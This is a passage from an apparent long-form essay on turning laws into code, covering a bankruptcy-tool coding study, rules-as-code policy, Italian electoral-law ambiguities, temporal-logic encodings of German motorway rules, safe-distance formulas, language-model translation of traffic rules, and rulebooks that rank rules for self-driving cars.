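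Major League Baseball, by comparison, automated a rule of its own, the strike zone. This is the space above home plate through which a pitcher must throw the ball, and the rulebook defines it by the batter's shoulders, trousers and kneecaps. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) describes the seven years the league spent working out how to automate the zone. The resulting system enforces a zone that differs from the rulebook's.

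The league also gave up on full automation in its major league games, where umpires make the calls and teams can appeal to the machine. In a 2024 survey, 54% of players and coaches preferred this arrangement and 8% wanted the machine to make every call. Wang and colleagues conclude that one should treat the technology as the rule and study how people experience it. A league can do this because it may change its own strike zone, but a carmaker has no authority to change a speed limit.

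### Fifteen teams and a bankruptcy statute

The second experiment used a harder law and gave some of the programmers legal help. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, gave fifteen teams up to five hours to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into a web tool. Five teams were single computer scientists, four were pairs of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a second- or third-year law student.

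The excerpt lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, including debts from fraud, child support and similar payments, and student loans, unless repaying the loan would cause "undue hardship". The tool had to ask users about their debts and tell them how the law applied. Courts agree that each type of debt needs a separate assessment. "Undue hardship" is much more open to interpretation, and American courts use two competing tests for it.

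Thirteen of the fifteen tools got the settled part of the law wrong. Several teams believed that a fraudster could escape a debt by enrolling as a student. One programmer admitted that this "doesn't seem right" but read the text that way. Other tools ended the questionnaire once a user reported owing child support, so a user who also had student loans might never learn that relief was possible.

Six of the nine computer science teams handled "undue hardship" by just asking users whether the phrase applied to them. Two borrowed a definition from disability law. One took the harshest possible reading, leaving out the exception and treating all student debt as permanent.

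Five of the six mixed teams wrote a test for hardship, and made it stricter than the courts do. One of the courts' tests is whether a debtor could keep up a "minimal" standard of living while repaying. Many of the law students replaced this with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people who were not in poverty. Another team asked whether users would be unable to afford "food, water, or minimal basic necessities", whereas judges have allowed debtors a little recreation, such as a television or a pet. So most of the harshness came from teams with a legal expert, who knew the phrase was vague and looked for a sharp line that a computer could apply. The sixth mixed team refused to draw such a line and sent users to a lawyer.

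### Why the lawyers did not fix it

Five of the six mixed teams built a tool with the wrong structure, as did eight of the nine others. With so few teams, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from legal help. But the five failures show that having a lawyer on the team does not guarantee the right structure.

Several of the law students clearly understood the statute, but errors arose when they explained it to their partners. Most wrote an outline of questions or drew a flowchart. These often did not specify whether the tool should stop after a "yes" or go on to the next question, and some gave no instructions for a person with several types of debt.

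The programmers then treated the outline as authoritative, even over later spoken corrections. In one team, the law student noticed that the tool jumped to the wrong question. The programmer pointed to the outline and replied that any problem must be in the questions, and the team changed nothing further. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

In the one mixed team that got the structure right, the law student read out passages from court decisions, asked what each program file did, and eventually wrote the instructions as if/else statements. The successful team without a lawyer was a pair who disagreed about the statute until one looked it up and persuaded the other.

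Escher and colleagues asked whether court clerks without legal training should be able to record the tool's output as the official outcome of a case. Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists still said yes, but none of the six law students did.

### From debt advice to robots

The study's participants were mostly students who worked for a few hours without professional engineering standards, and Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to firms with large budgets and long timelines. Carmakers have both, and unlike developers of legal-advice tools, they can see in the logs when a car brakes hard or hits something. However, a misread statute may never show up that way. If a programmer thinks a bus lane opens to cars at six when the posted time is seven, the car will drive in the lane illegally every evening without the hard braking or collision that would alert engineers.

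The handover problem probably applies to robots too, because robot makers also divide the work between people who know the law and people who write the code. A strict notation would help with some of it. In the Monterey group's automaton, every goal needs a next step for every possible result, so nobody can forget to specify what follows a "yes". But the notation wouldn't prevent a programmer from using the poverty line where another test would be fairer.

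It is less clear that robot makers would also make the law harsher. A debt tool that is too strict harms the debtor rather than the programmer. But an overly cautious robotaxi makes trips slower and annoys passengers, so the company has a reason to err in the other direction. More generally, people who have to encode a vague standard look for a number that is easy to encode, and that number may be too strict or too lenient.

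Robots also have the problem of grounding, which the debt tools avoided by asking users for the facts.

### Publishing an official version

One reply to both experiments is that private programmers should not have to interpret statutes. Under a policy called "rules as code", a government publishes the ordinary text of its rules together with an official version that computers can run. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (Coppola, 2026) explains that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, advocates this because every firm otherwise has to interpret the text for itself. According to *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022), such projects can also expose inconsistencies in regulations and make them less ambiguous.

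With one official program, all 52 students in the speeding experiment would have issued the same number of tickets. Someone would still have to choose whether the invented driver above deserves eleven tickets, two or one, but it would be a public body, and people could object to its choice. Shay and colleagues recommended a similar body to set standards for automated enforcement systems, with code open to inspection.

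*When logic lays down the law* (2018) examines the European rules for tachographs, the devices that record how long lorry drivers spend at the wheel. Software already enforces these rules, but the paper finds them so often unclear that programmers, rather than legislators, end up deciding what is legal.

Under rules as code, whoever writes the official program interprets the law. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) points out that a coder's reading, however reasonable, is only one of several. If nobody justifies the choice, a decision based on it may be arbitrary and the public authority may be liable. A government would have to publish its reasons along with the code, because the code shows how the program works but not why the coder read the law that way.

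It would also need people who can check the program against the statute, and they are scarce. The designers of Catala, a programming language for legislation, showed French lawyers some of their code. After 15 minutes of questions and answers, many more of the lawyers could follow it, but a large number still would not certify that it matched the law exactly (*Catala*, 2021). The designers blamed this mainly on the choice of the US tax code as the law to show them.

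*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also finds that too few people are fluent in both law and logic to write statutes directly as code. It proposes that language models translate the law, formal systems verify the translation and humans adjudicate. Researchers have tried such translation on traffic law too. Somebody still has to judge whether the translation is faithful to the statute, which is where most of Escher's teams failed. Writing rules in code also doesn't prevent bad rules. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) describes mathematical faults in European traffic regulations, some of which could have gone unnoticed even in pseudocode.

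### One electoral law, three parliaments

Competent people can also write conflicting programs from a text in which every word is clear. Coppola took three readings that Crafa had identified of Italy's electoral law and ran them on the votes from the 2022 general election.

The law first fixes how many seats each party or coalition gets nationally, then spreads those seats over 27 constituencies. In each constituency, a party gets the whole-number part of its share. The leftover seats go to the parties with the largest fractions, except for any party that has already reached its national total. The law does not specify the order of these steps across constituencies. If officials finish one constituency before starting the next, a party can reach its total early and become ineligible for leftover seats in later constituencies.

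This one-by-one reading replaced four of the deputies elected under the method Italy uses in practice. Reversing the order of the constituencies replaced six, and 1,000 random orders produced 560 different outcomes. A third reading left two seats that no rule in the text could fill. Programming errors are unlikely to explain these differences, because Coppola's version of the official method matched 389 of the 391 seats it covered, name by name.

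Here the order of the steps is missing, whereas the problem in Hart's example of vehicles in the park was the meaning of a word. Traffic law has a similar gap at unmarked crossroads where drivers must give way to the right. If four cars arrive at once, each must wait for the one on its right, and none may go. Human drivers solve this by waving somebody through, but robots need a tie-breaking rule that the law doesn't supply.

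Disagreements like these can be useful if they are found early enough. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compares several encodings of the same EU provision, all written by language models, and looks for conditions under which the provision applies according to one encoding but not another. A language model then turns each conflict into a concrete scenario, and a person judges which reading is more faithful. This is a much better use of a lawyer's time than reading code. Applied to the speeding programs, the method would skip a car doing 60 in a 30 zone and produce a scenario with one doing 33.

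The method cannot find a mistake that all the encodings share. Several of Escher's teams made the same error about fraud and student loans, and comparing their tools would have shown agreement on that point. An outside record of correct answers would help, but *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) finds that researchers generally check encodings against a government's own code, a calculator, a single official outcome or the encodings themselves.

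### When the code and the text disagree

An official program can conflict with the law. Coppola recounts a case from New South Wales, Australia, where the law on counting council votes was ambiguous about which transfer of votes counted as the "last". The official specification added to the confusion because its prose contradicted its pseudocode. The certified software implemented the defective reading and changed the result of a council election.

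A legislature has to decide in advance whether the text or the code prevails when they conflict. If the text prevails, a robotaxi company could run the government's program and still break the law, which removes much of the reason for using it. If the code prevails, every bug is law until somebody amends it. *When logic lays down the law* raises this second option for tachographs. The cryptocurrency platform Ethereum popularised the same principle with the slogan "code is law". Faith in the principle declined after an attacker exploited a flaw in the code of TheDAO, an investment fund, and drained money from it.

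A legislature could also let the text prevail but protect anyone who relied on the official program before a court found the error. This seems fairest to companies, but it does not help a cyclist injured by the error. It also requires every robot to receive the correction promptly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would check each act of an AI agent, including a physical robot, against the law in force at that moment. But a delivery robot without a radio link would still use the version it had when it left the shop.

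## German motorway rules written in temporal logic

Matthias Althoff's group of computer scientists at the Technical University of Munich has been turning traffic law into formulas since about 2015, whereas the programmers who encoded a speed limit and a bankruptcy statute had between five hours and two weeks. The group has had advice from lawyers and some funding from BMW. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, sets out the group's rules for motorways, which have no crossroads and no oncoming traffic.

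Even motorway rules are loosely worded. The Straßenverkehrsordnung (StVO), Germany's road traffic regulation, requires a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle ahead and forbids driving so slowly "as to impede the flow of traffic". Maierhofer and colleagues say the wording is loose because courts must be able to judge cases with little evidence. A self-driving car records the traffic around it, so people can check its driving against much more precise rules.

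### From statute to formula

The method has four steps. The researchers first collect the legal sources for a rule: the StVO, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (a 1968 treaty on which many countries base their traffic codes), a legal commentary and court decisions. They then restate the rule in exact but ordinary language, including when it applies, so that lawyers can check it. Next they define the necessary terms, and finally they combine these into a formula. The plain-language version is a sensible precaution because many of Escher's teams made mistakes when a law student handed an outline to a programmer.

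Court decisions can change a rule's formula. The StVO doesn't define overtaking, and earlier researchers took it to mean changing lane, passing a vehicle and moving back. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) instead follows a 1968 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that passing is enough. Under the court's definition, but not the earlier one, a driver who passes in the right-hand lane and stays there breaks the ban on overtaking on the right.

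The defined terms are predicates, statements that are true or false at a given moment. Two vehicles are "in the same lane" if their bodies touch at least one of the same lanes, so a car straddling a line is in the same lane as the traffic on both sides. One vehicle is "in front of" another if its rear bumper is ahead of the other's front bumper.

### Adding time to logic

Ordinary logic can express "if A and B, then C", but it has no notation for order or duration. Temporal logic adds some. The Munich group uses a version called metric temporal logic, whose operators can carry a time limit in seconds:

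- G(p), "always": p is true now and at every later moment.
- F[0,5](p), "within a time": p is true at some moment in the next five seconds.
- P(p), "previously": p was true one time step ago.
- O[0,3](p), "once": p was true at some moment in the last three seconds.

Esterle and colleagues use linear temporal logic, which cannot specify times in seconds but has an "until" operator. It suits overtaking on the right because that manoeuvre is a sequence in which a car stays behind another until it is to the other car's right, then stays to the right until it is in front.

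### The safe-distance rule and its exception

With slightly simplified names, the Munich safe-distance rule is:

G( same_lane(ego, other) ∧ ahead(other, ego) ∧ ¬O[0,3]( cut_in(other, ego) ∧ P(¬cut_in(other, ego)) ) ⇒ safe_distance(ego, other) )

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", ⇒ means "if … then", and "ego" is what engineers call the robot car. The formula requires the robot car to keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in the same lane, unless that vehicle started to cut in during the last three seconds.

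The P(¬cut_in) part picks out the start of the manoeuvre, when the other car is cutting in but was not doing so a moment earlier. Without it, the three seconds would start at the end of the cut-in. If a lorry took six seconds to drift across, the car behind would be excused for nine seconds instead of three.

Suppose the robot car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when a car travelling at 25 m/s starts to cut in 35 metres ahead. The robot car brakes gently, at 2 m/s², until the speeds match.

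| Seconds since the cut-in began | Robot car's speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Gap needed (m) | Does the exception apply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30 | 35.0 | 47.2 | Yes |
| 1 | 28 | 31.0 | 37.9 | Yes |
| 2 | 26 | 29.0 | 29.2 | Yes |
| 3 | 25 | 28.8 | 25.0 | Yes |
| 4 | 25 | 28.8 | 25.0 | No |

For about two seconds the gap is too short, but the exception allows this. If the robot car had kept going at 30, the gap would have shrunk to 20 metres after three seconds, and the car would have broken the rule from then on.

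The researchers chose the three-second figure, which does not come from the StVO. The statute requires a sufficient distance "as a rule", which allows exceptions without listing them.

### How large a safe distance is

The StVO defines a sufficient distance by its purpose: the driver behind must be able to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes. The number follows from some school physics. A car that travels at speed v and brakes at a stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers v²/(2a) metres. The car behind also covers some distance during its reaction time t, before it brakes at all. If v₁ and a₁ belong to the car behind and v₂ and a₂ to the car ahead, the gap must be at least:

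d = v₁t + v₁²/(2a₁) − v₂²/(2a₂)

For example, a car travels at 30 m/s behind one travelling at 25 m/s, with a reaction time of 1 second and a braking deceleration of 8 m/s² for both.

- Travelled while reacting: 30 × 1 = 30 metres.
- Travelled while braking, car behind: 30²/16 = 56.3 metres.
- Travelled while braking, car ahead: 25²/16 = 39.1 metres.
- Gap needed: 30 + 56.3 − 39.1 = about 47 metres.

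This formula compares only where the two cars stop, which is not always enough. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, worked through every case in Isabelle, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. Suppose a sports car at 30 m/s, which can brake at 10 m/s², is behind a van at 20 m/s, which can brake at only 4 m/s². The sports car needs 45 metres to stop and the van needs 50. With no reaction time, the formula gives minus 5 metres, which implies that any gap is safe. But the sports car is faster at first and will hit the van within 1.7 seconds unless it starts more than 8.3 metres behind. Rizaldi and colleagues derived a second formula for such cases, (v₁ − v₂)²/(2(a₁ − a₂)). Maierhofer and colleagues avoid such cases by assuming that the vehicle ahead can always brake harder.

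German drivers learn a simpler rule, "half the speedometer", which sets the minimum distance in metres at half the speed in km/h. At 108 km/h this gives 54 metres, and at any speed it amounts to 1.8 seconds of travel. The rule ignores the speed of the car ahead. When both cars are travelling at 108 km/h, it is stricter than the formula, which gives 30 metres. It is dangerously lax for a car approaching a stationary queue at that speed, where the formula gives 86 metres.

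Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a model that Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. It is a general definition of careful driving rather than a reading of one country's statute, and its assumptions are more pessimistic. The car behind may accelerate, at a rate b, throughout its reaction time and then brake only moderately, while the car ahead brakes as hard as it can:

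d = v₁t + ½bt² + (v₁ + bt)²/(2a₁) − v₂²/(2a₂)

Esterle and colleagues note that the model covers right of way as well as distance, but can check the robot car against only one other vehicle at a time.

Chinese law gives following distances in metres. *Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2023) encodes them as 100 metres above 100 km/h and 50 metres otherwise. This is easy to program, but a driver who speeds up from 100 to 101 km/h needs twice the gap.

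| Method | Gap needed at 30 m/s behind 25 m/s |
| --- | --- |
| Formula, no reaction time, braking 8 m/s² | 17 m |
| Formula with the Munich group's values (0.3 s; braking 10 behind, 10.5 ahead) | 24 m |
| Formula, 1 s reaction, braking 8 m/s² | 47 m |
| Half the speedometer | 54 m |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, accelerating at 2 m/s² for 1 s, then braking at 8 | 56 m |
| Chinese rule as Ma and colleagues encoded it | 100 m |
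| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, as above but braking at only 4 | 120 m |

The largest gap is seven times the smallest, mostly because of different assumptions about reactions and brakes. The StVO does not specify either.

### Numbers the law does not supply

The safe distance follows from a stated purpose, but for other phrases the researchers had to find a number in a court ruling or make one up.

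| Words in the StVO | Number in the formula | Who chose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No sharp braking without a "compelling reason" | Braking harder than 2 m/s² is sharp | Maierhofer and colleagues |
| Not so slow "as to impede the flow of traffic" | Less than 15 m/s (54 km/h) below the permitted or suggested speed | Maierhofer and colleagues |
| Overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed | 10 km/h faster | A court, for lorries; Esterle and colleagues extended it to cars |
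| Exceptions for dense traffic | Eight or more vehicles within 20 metres | Esterle and colleagues |

The threshold for dense traffic is hard to reach. On a two-lane carriageway, eight other vehicles fit within 20 metres only if traffic has almost stopped.

The formula for a "compelling reason" has a bigger gap, because it allows sharp braking only when the vehicle ahead is too close or slowing down. A car that brakes hard for a deer on an otherwise empty road therefore breaks the rule.

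The word "impede" raises another problem. Where the limit is 100 km/h, the Munich threshold allows a car to drive at 50 km/h. Henry Prakken, whose study of Dutch traffic law lists the obstacles to encoding it, recounts how Californian police stopped a Google self-driving car for driving at 24 miles per hour in a 35 zone with a queue behind it. That is only about 18 km/h below the limit, so the car would easily have passed the Munich test. The test is for motorways, but the Californian wording is very similar. Esterle and colleagues mention an alternative that compares a car's speed with the average speed of the vehicles around it. This could also fail, because drivers stuck behind a slow car are driving just as slowly.

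It is much easier to legislate for a car's brakes than for how a driver uses them. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (McLachlan, Neil and colleagues, 2021) contrasts the detailed European directive on brake design with the driver's duty of due care, which includes braking when necessary and not otherwise. The directive gives manufacturers technical instructions that translate readily into logic, while the driver's duty is set out in flexible terms that take knowledge of the physical and social world to apply. A robot car's software has to satisfy rules like the driver's, although its developers are used to technical instructions.

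### Exceptions that nobody listed

Esterle and colleagues handle an exception by adding its negation to the "if" part of the rule. Their ban on passing on the right applies if the car is not in an acceleration lane, a lane that leaves the main carriageway, or dense traffic, and is either outside a town or on a motorway. This works well for exceptions that a legislator wrote down.

Prakken argues that traffic law also contains unwritten exceptions. A general article of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids endangering or impeding traffic. It covers dangerous behaviour that no specific rule addresses, and it creates an implicit exception to every specific rule, since a driver must not follow a rule when doing so would cause danger. A programmer can't write the negation of that exception into a rule's "if" part as a complete list of conditions, because the list would have to include every way that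 following the rule might be dangerous.

Prakken describes two ways to handle known exceptions. One is to build them into each rule, as Esterle's group does. The other is to keep rules and exceptions separate, as the statute does, and add priorities, so that a police officer's signal overrides a traffic light and a traffic light overrides a sign. The second version is easier for lawyers to compare with the statute. Prakken considers both approaches well understood and thinks that getting a car to recognise the police officer is harder.

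Prakken also points out that some illegal driving is socially acceptable, such as crossing a line to get round a stationary vehicle when nothing is coming. On this view, the law should guide a robot car without dictating everything it does. Esterle and colleagues found a contradiction in the StVO, which gives motorway traffic right of way over joining traffic but also requires drivers to let others merge in turn where a lane ends, without making either rule an exception to the other.

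*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* describes a British project in which a program advises the car's software but leaves the final decision to it. The program holds 313 hand-coded rules from the Highway Code. It receives the car's beliefs and intentions and returns a list of actions marked "must" or "should". The programmers marked each rule as applying in standard or emergency driving, but did not check whether the actions conflict. The car's software also has to interpret some of the rules' vague terms, such as "visibility seriously reduced", which is an input to the rule on fog lights.

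### What recorded drivers did

Three groups ran their safe-distance rules on recordings of real traffic.

| Recording | Reaction time assumed | What they counted | Share that broke the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Highway 101 (Rizaldi and colleagues) | None | Single data points | 0.26% |
| Merging traffic in China (Esterle and colleagues) | 1 s | Driving time | About 4% |
| Merging traffic in Germany (Esterle and colleagues) | 1 s | Driving time | About 8% |
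| German motorways (Maierhofer and colleagues) | 0.3 s | Vehicles, over several seconds each | 37% |

These figures are less contradictory than they look, because a driver who is too close for half a second adds almost nothing to a share of driving time but still counts as an offender in the last row.

Of the more than 2,500 vehicles in the last study, 78% kept to the speed limits and only 37% obeyed every rule tested. The distance formula is lenient, so the low compliance doesn't necessarily mean that the formulas are too strict. With the Munich group's values, two cars both travelling at 108 km/h need a gap of only 11 metres, and a driver who stays closer than that at a steady speed is tailgating.

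Some of the offenders were probably about to overtake. A car at 40 m/s coming up behind a lorry at 22 m/s needs a gap of 69 metres. A driver who waits until 50 metres to pull out breaks the rule, although many drivers would see nothing wrong with it. The results don't separate these drivers from the tailgaters.

Three of the rules had perfect scores: no stopping, no U-turns or reversing, and forming an emergency lane in a jam. None of those situations came up in the recordings, so the scores show only that the formulas raised no false alarms.

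Recordings also help researchers find mistakes in their definitions. Esterle and colleagues treat a violation rate near 100% as a likely sign of a mistake in the formula, and they corrected several terms this way. But if researchers adjust a definition until most drivers pass, they encode how people drive rather than what the law requires. Roughly one lane change in four failed Esterle's test for a safe distance to the car behind, in both countries, and researchers can't tell from the recordings alone whether the test or the drivers were at fault.

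A robot car doesn't have to copy these habits. Ma and colleagues added a module that predicts violations and corrects the planned path. In simulations based on recorded Chinese traffic, the module raised overall compliance with four motorway rules from 14% to 84%.

### Checking a rule while driving

One Munich rule forbids a car to move into the right-hand lane if a vehicle ahead on the slip road is going to join the motorway. A researcher checking the rule against a recording can see whether the vehicle joined. A runtime monitor in a moving car has to predict this, so its verdict may be wrong even if the formula is correct.

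*MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) checks a rule separately for each action the robot car might take. In its example, the car's lane is about to split. The car and the vehicle in the left lane are both travelling at 5 m/s, and the vehicle in the right lane is travelling at 2 m/s. The rule requires at least two seconds before any collision, so going left is safe and going right violates the rule. Each check takes less than a millisecond. However, the program assumes that every other vehicle keeps its current acceleration, so the result may no longer hold if another vehicle brakes.

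A yes-or-no result is also rather crude for a car choosing between paths. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, describe signal temporal logic, a variant that measures how far a car is from breaking a rule, or how badly it has broken it. They also call encoding an entire traffic code arduous, and most projects cover only part of one. The Munich group has since extended its work to junctions, with and without traffic lights, in Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff's *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*.

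### Language models as translators

Writing formulas by hand is slow, so researchers have tried generating them with language models. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, now an old model, on twenty rules that German courts have derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. The model had to write each rule in Prolog, and people judged the results.

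With 19 worked examples in the prompt, the model got 12 of the 20 rules right. It got 11 right when the researchers first rewrote the rules in a stricter form of English. The best method used no examples and got 15 right (75%). It required the model to identify who may or must not do what, describe the road scene (including anything the rule leaves out), write the code, and explain it. With only 20 rules, its three-rule lead could be due to chance.

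Some mistakes were basic, such as using "and" instead of "or" in one version of the code for a lane marked "straight ahead or left". Prolog has no built-in operators for time, so "stop until the light turns green" tended to become a plain ban. For vague terms, the model wrote a predicate such as "safe distance" without giving it a number, which is faithful to the law but not something a car can use.

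Comparing several translations of the same rule, as *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* does with EU law, would have caught only some of the errors. Of Zin's twenty rules, all three methods got seven right and three wrong, and they split on the other ten. A reviewer who looked only at the splits would have caught two of the best method's five errors. One of the rules that all three methods got wrong forbids a driver to start overtaking if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. None of the translations captured the link between the narrow lane and the ban.

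In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a language model for a different task, working out what Chinese law requires in a particular scenario. The model first has to find the provisions that apply. The researchers split the law into 310 provisions and matched them to a catalogue of 227 scenario features, such as "T-intersection". Without help, a small open model found 96% of the correct matches, but only 19% of the matches it proposed were correct. It linked almost any provision that mentioned traffic lights to junctions and crosswalks. After training on the catalogue, it still found 95% of the correct matches, and 76% of the matches it proposed were correct.

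The model then generated statements of what the car must and must not do. Jian and colleagues report accuracy gains of 36.9% for duties and 38.2% for prohibitions. They measured accuracy by how closely the model's text resembled human-written requirements in wording and meaning. This is a weak test for law, since "the car must stop" and "the car must not stop" share almost all their words.

### Cheaper proofs

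Formal verification has long required a lot of labour because experts had to write most of the proofs. Rizaldi's group needed about 130 lines of proof for just one of its theorems about safe distance. Language models can now write machine-checkable proofs, which greatly reduces that labour. It may soon be practical for a carmaker to prove that its planning software obeys every formula in a rule set like the Munich one, at least in a model of the traffic.

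Such a proof would show that the software matches the formulas, but not that the formulas match the law. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* illustrates this with an invented speed limit of 35 km/h for industrial areas when it rains. The formula "if P and Q, then R" is exact once P, Q and R are each true or false, but someone has to decide whether drizzle makes Q true, and no theorem covers that decision. Rizaldi and colleagues acknowledge that one still has to trust their specification of a safe distance. They assumed no reaction time, so their proven answer in the example above is 17 metres, and a human driver who relied on it would crash.

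A formula can also contain a simple mistake. Maierhofer and colleagues' printed definition of unnecessary braking has the form "if the car is decelerating, then …", followed by the tests for a good reason. In logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false, so the definition counts a car at a steady speed as braking unnecessarily, and a car can obey the rule only by constantly slowing down. Replacing "if … then" with "and" fixes the error. The group's software must have worked differently, because 95% of the recorded vehicles passed. But a proof assistant would accept the printed definition, and a language model could then quickly prove that a car that never stops slowing down complies with the rule.

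Anyone who tried the printed formula on a recording of normal traffic would notice this mistake within minutes. A badly chosen threshold is harder to notice, because a formula that lets a car drive at 50 km/h in a 100 km/h zone runs without problems, and nearly every recorded driver satisfies it. Whether such a car impedes traffic is a legal question that may stay open until a court has to decide it.

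## Ranking rules so that a car knows which to break

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in a driverless car's lane and the van's driver has left. The centre line is solid, so the car may not cross it, and the local code, unlike Britain's, makes no exception for passing a stationary vehicle. The car can wait behind the van without breaking any rule, but it may be stuck there all afternoon.

Absolute rules don't work when an obstacle blocks the car's lane. If they forbid crossing the centre line and don't require progress, the car waits indefinitely. If they also require it to keep moving towards its destination, every option breaks a rule. Most human drivers would check for oncoming traffic and go round the obstacle. For the car to do the same, its software needs a ranking of the rules by importance.

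### Scores and priorities

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company nuTonomy ranked rules so that its self-driving cars could choose which to break. A "rulebook" is a set of rules, each with a score, and an order of priority among them.

The score measures how badly a trajectory, which includes the movements of everyone else on the road, breaks the rule. Zero means full compliance. If every speed above a 45 km/h limit scored 1, driving at 46 km/h would count as being as bad as driving at 90. Censi and colleagues suggest using the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the highest excess. Under the second option, a car that speeds for 10 seconds and peaks at 50 km/h scores 10 × 5 = 50. For hitting people, they suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so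 that a car still brakes when it can't avoid a crash.

The order of priority is partial, which means that it may leave some pairs of rules unranked. It determines how two trajectories compare. Trajectory x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x breaks worse than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x breaks less badly. In symbols:

x ≲ y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ > r with r′(x) < r′(y)

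If this holds in one direction only, one trajectory is strictly better.

The van case adapts one of the nuTonomy examples. Avoiding collisions ranks first and not getting stuck ranks second. Not crossing the solid line and keeping one metre away from stationary vehicles both rank below these, but are not ranked against each other.

| Trajectory | Collision | Stuck (1 = yes) | Seconds over the line | Centimetres short of 1 m clearance |
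| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Squeezing past does worse than waiting on the clearance rule but better on a higher rule, because the car doesn't get stuck. Waiting does no better on the only rule above that one. So squeezing past beats waiting, and crossing the line beats it for the same reason. If a lorry is coming the other way, crossing would cause a collision, so it ranks last. If the lane is also too narrow to squeeze past, the car waits, without any change to the rules.

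Not getting stuck is usually a goal rather than a law. In a rulebook, both are rules, and a car makes an illegal crossing instead of waiting only because someone ranked that goal above the law.

### What a partial order leaves open

The rules in the example don't determine whether the car should squeeze past or cross, because each option is worse than the other on one of two unranked rules. Censi and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a shared rulebook can fix the priorities people care about and leave the rest to others.

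A country could start from an international rulebook and refine it in three ways: rank two unranked rules, merge two rules of equal rank into one score, or add a new rule at the bottom. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these reverses a preference set by the original rulebook. Adding a rule near the top is riskier, since it can overturn any preference that depends on the rules below. If a country ranks not crossing the lane line above keeping clearance, its cars squeeze past a stopped van, while cars in a country with the opposite ranking cross the line. In nuTonomy's planning experiments with a stationary vehicle, the two rankings produced these paths.

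The work of ranking grows quickly with the number of rules. The company's software had about 15 rules, but Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals", which would make 19,900 pairs. They proposed sorting the rules into about a dozen ranked groups instead. This is much more manageable, but it assumes that every rule in a group should rank the same against the other groups.

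### Adding up penalties instead

A more common method gives each violation a weight and picks the trajectory with the lowest total. This always produces an answer, but many small violations can outweigh a serious one. If hitting a cyclist adds 1,000 points and each second of delay adds 5, a car that can pass the van now only by hitting a cyclist will do so when the alternative is to wait more than 200 seconds.

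| Option | Cyclists hit | Seconds of delay | Weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go now | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Wait four minutes | 0 | 240 | 1,200 |

The planner that weights the rules hits the cyclist. Under strict ranking, the rule against collisions takes priority, so the car waits whether the delay is four minutes or four hours.

The obvious fix is a bigger weight. At a million points per cyclist, the delay would have to exceed 55 hours. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, written at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of the lorry maker Daimler Truck. Their planner sorts nine families of rules into four tiers (safety, traffic rules, comfort and efficiency), with weights from 100 million down to 1. They acknowledge that a large enough gain on a lower tier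 can still outweigh a violation on a higher one. With weights this far apart, the gain must be much larger than the violation. The planner squares each violation, so following 10 metres too closely incurs the same penalty as straying 1 millimetre too far towards the road edge.

In return, the planner is fast, typically needing 28 milliseconds per plan in simulations based on 150 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo. The slowest plan took 5.74 seconds without a time limit and 104 milliseconds with one. On average, the planner obeyed safety and traffic rules about as well as the recorded human drivers. But its compliance with the speed limit was 2.3 percentage points lower, and it has no term for 12 of the 25 rules in the test, including stop signs and giving way at pedestrian crossings.

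Strict ranking has the opposite fault, because a trivial difference on a higher rule overrides a huge difference on a lower one. If the rule against touching the line outranks the clearance rule, a car that touches the line for a tenth of a second ranks below one that stays off the line but passes a centimetre from the van.

### Planners that minimise violations in order

If a rulebook ranks every pair of rules, it orders trajectories lexicographically. The trajectory that breaks the top rule less is better, and each lower rule matters only when trajectories tie on all the rules above it. The straightforward way to plan is to find the trajectories that break the first rule least, search among those for the ones that break the second least, and so on, but this is slow.

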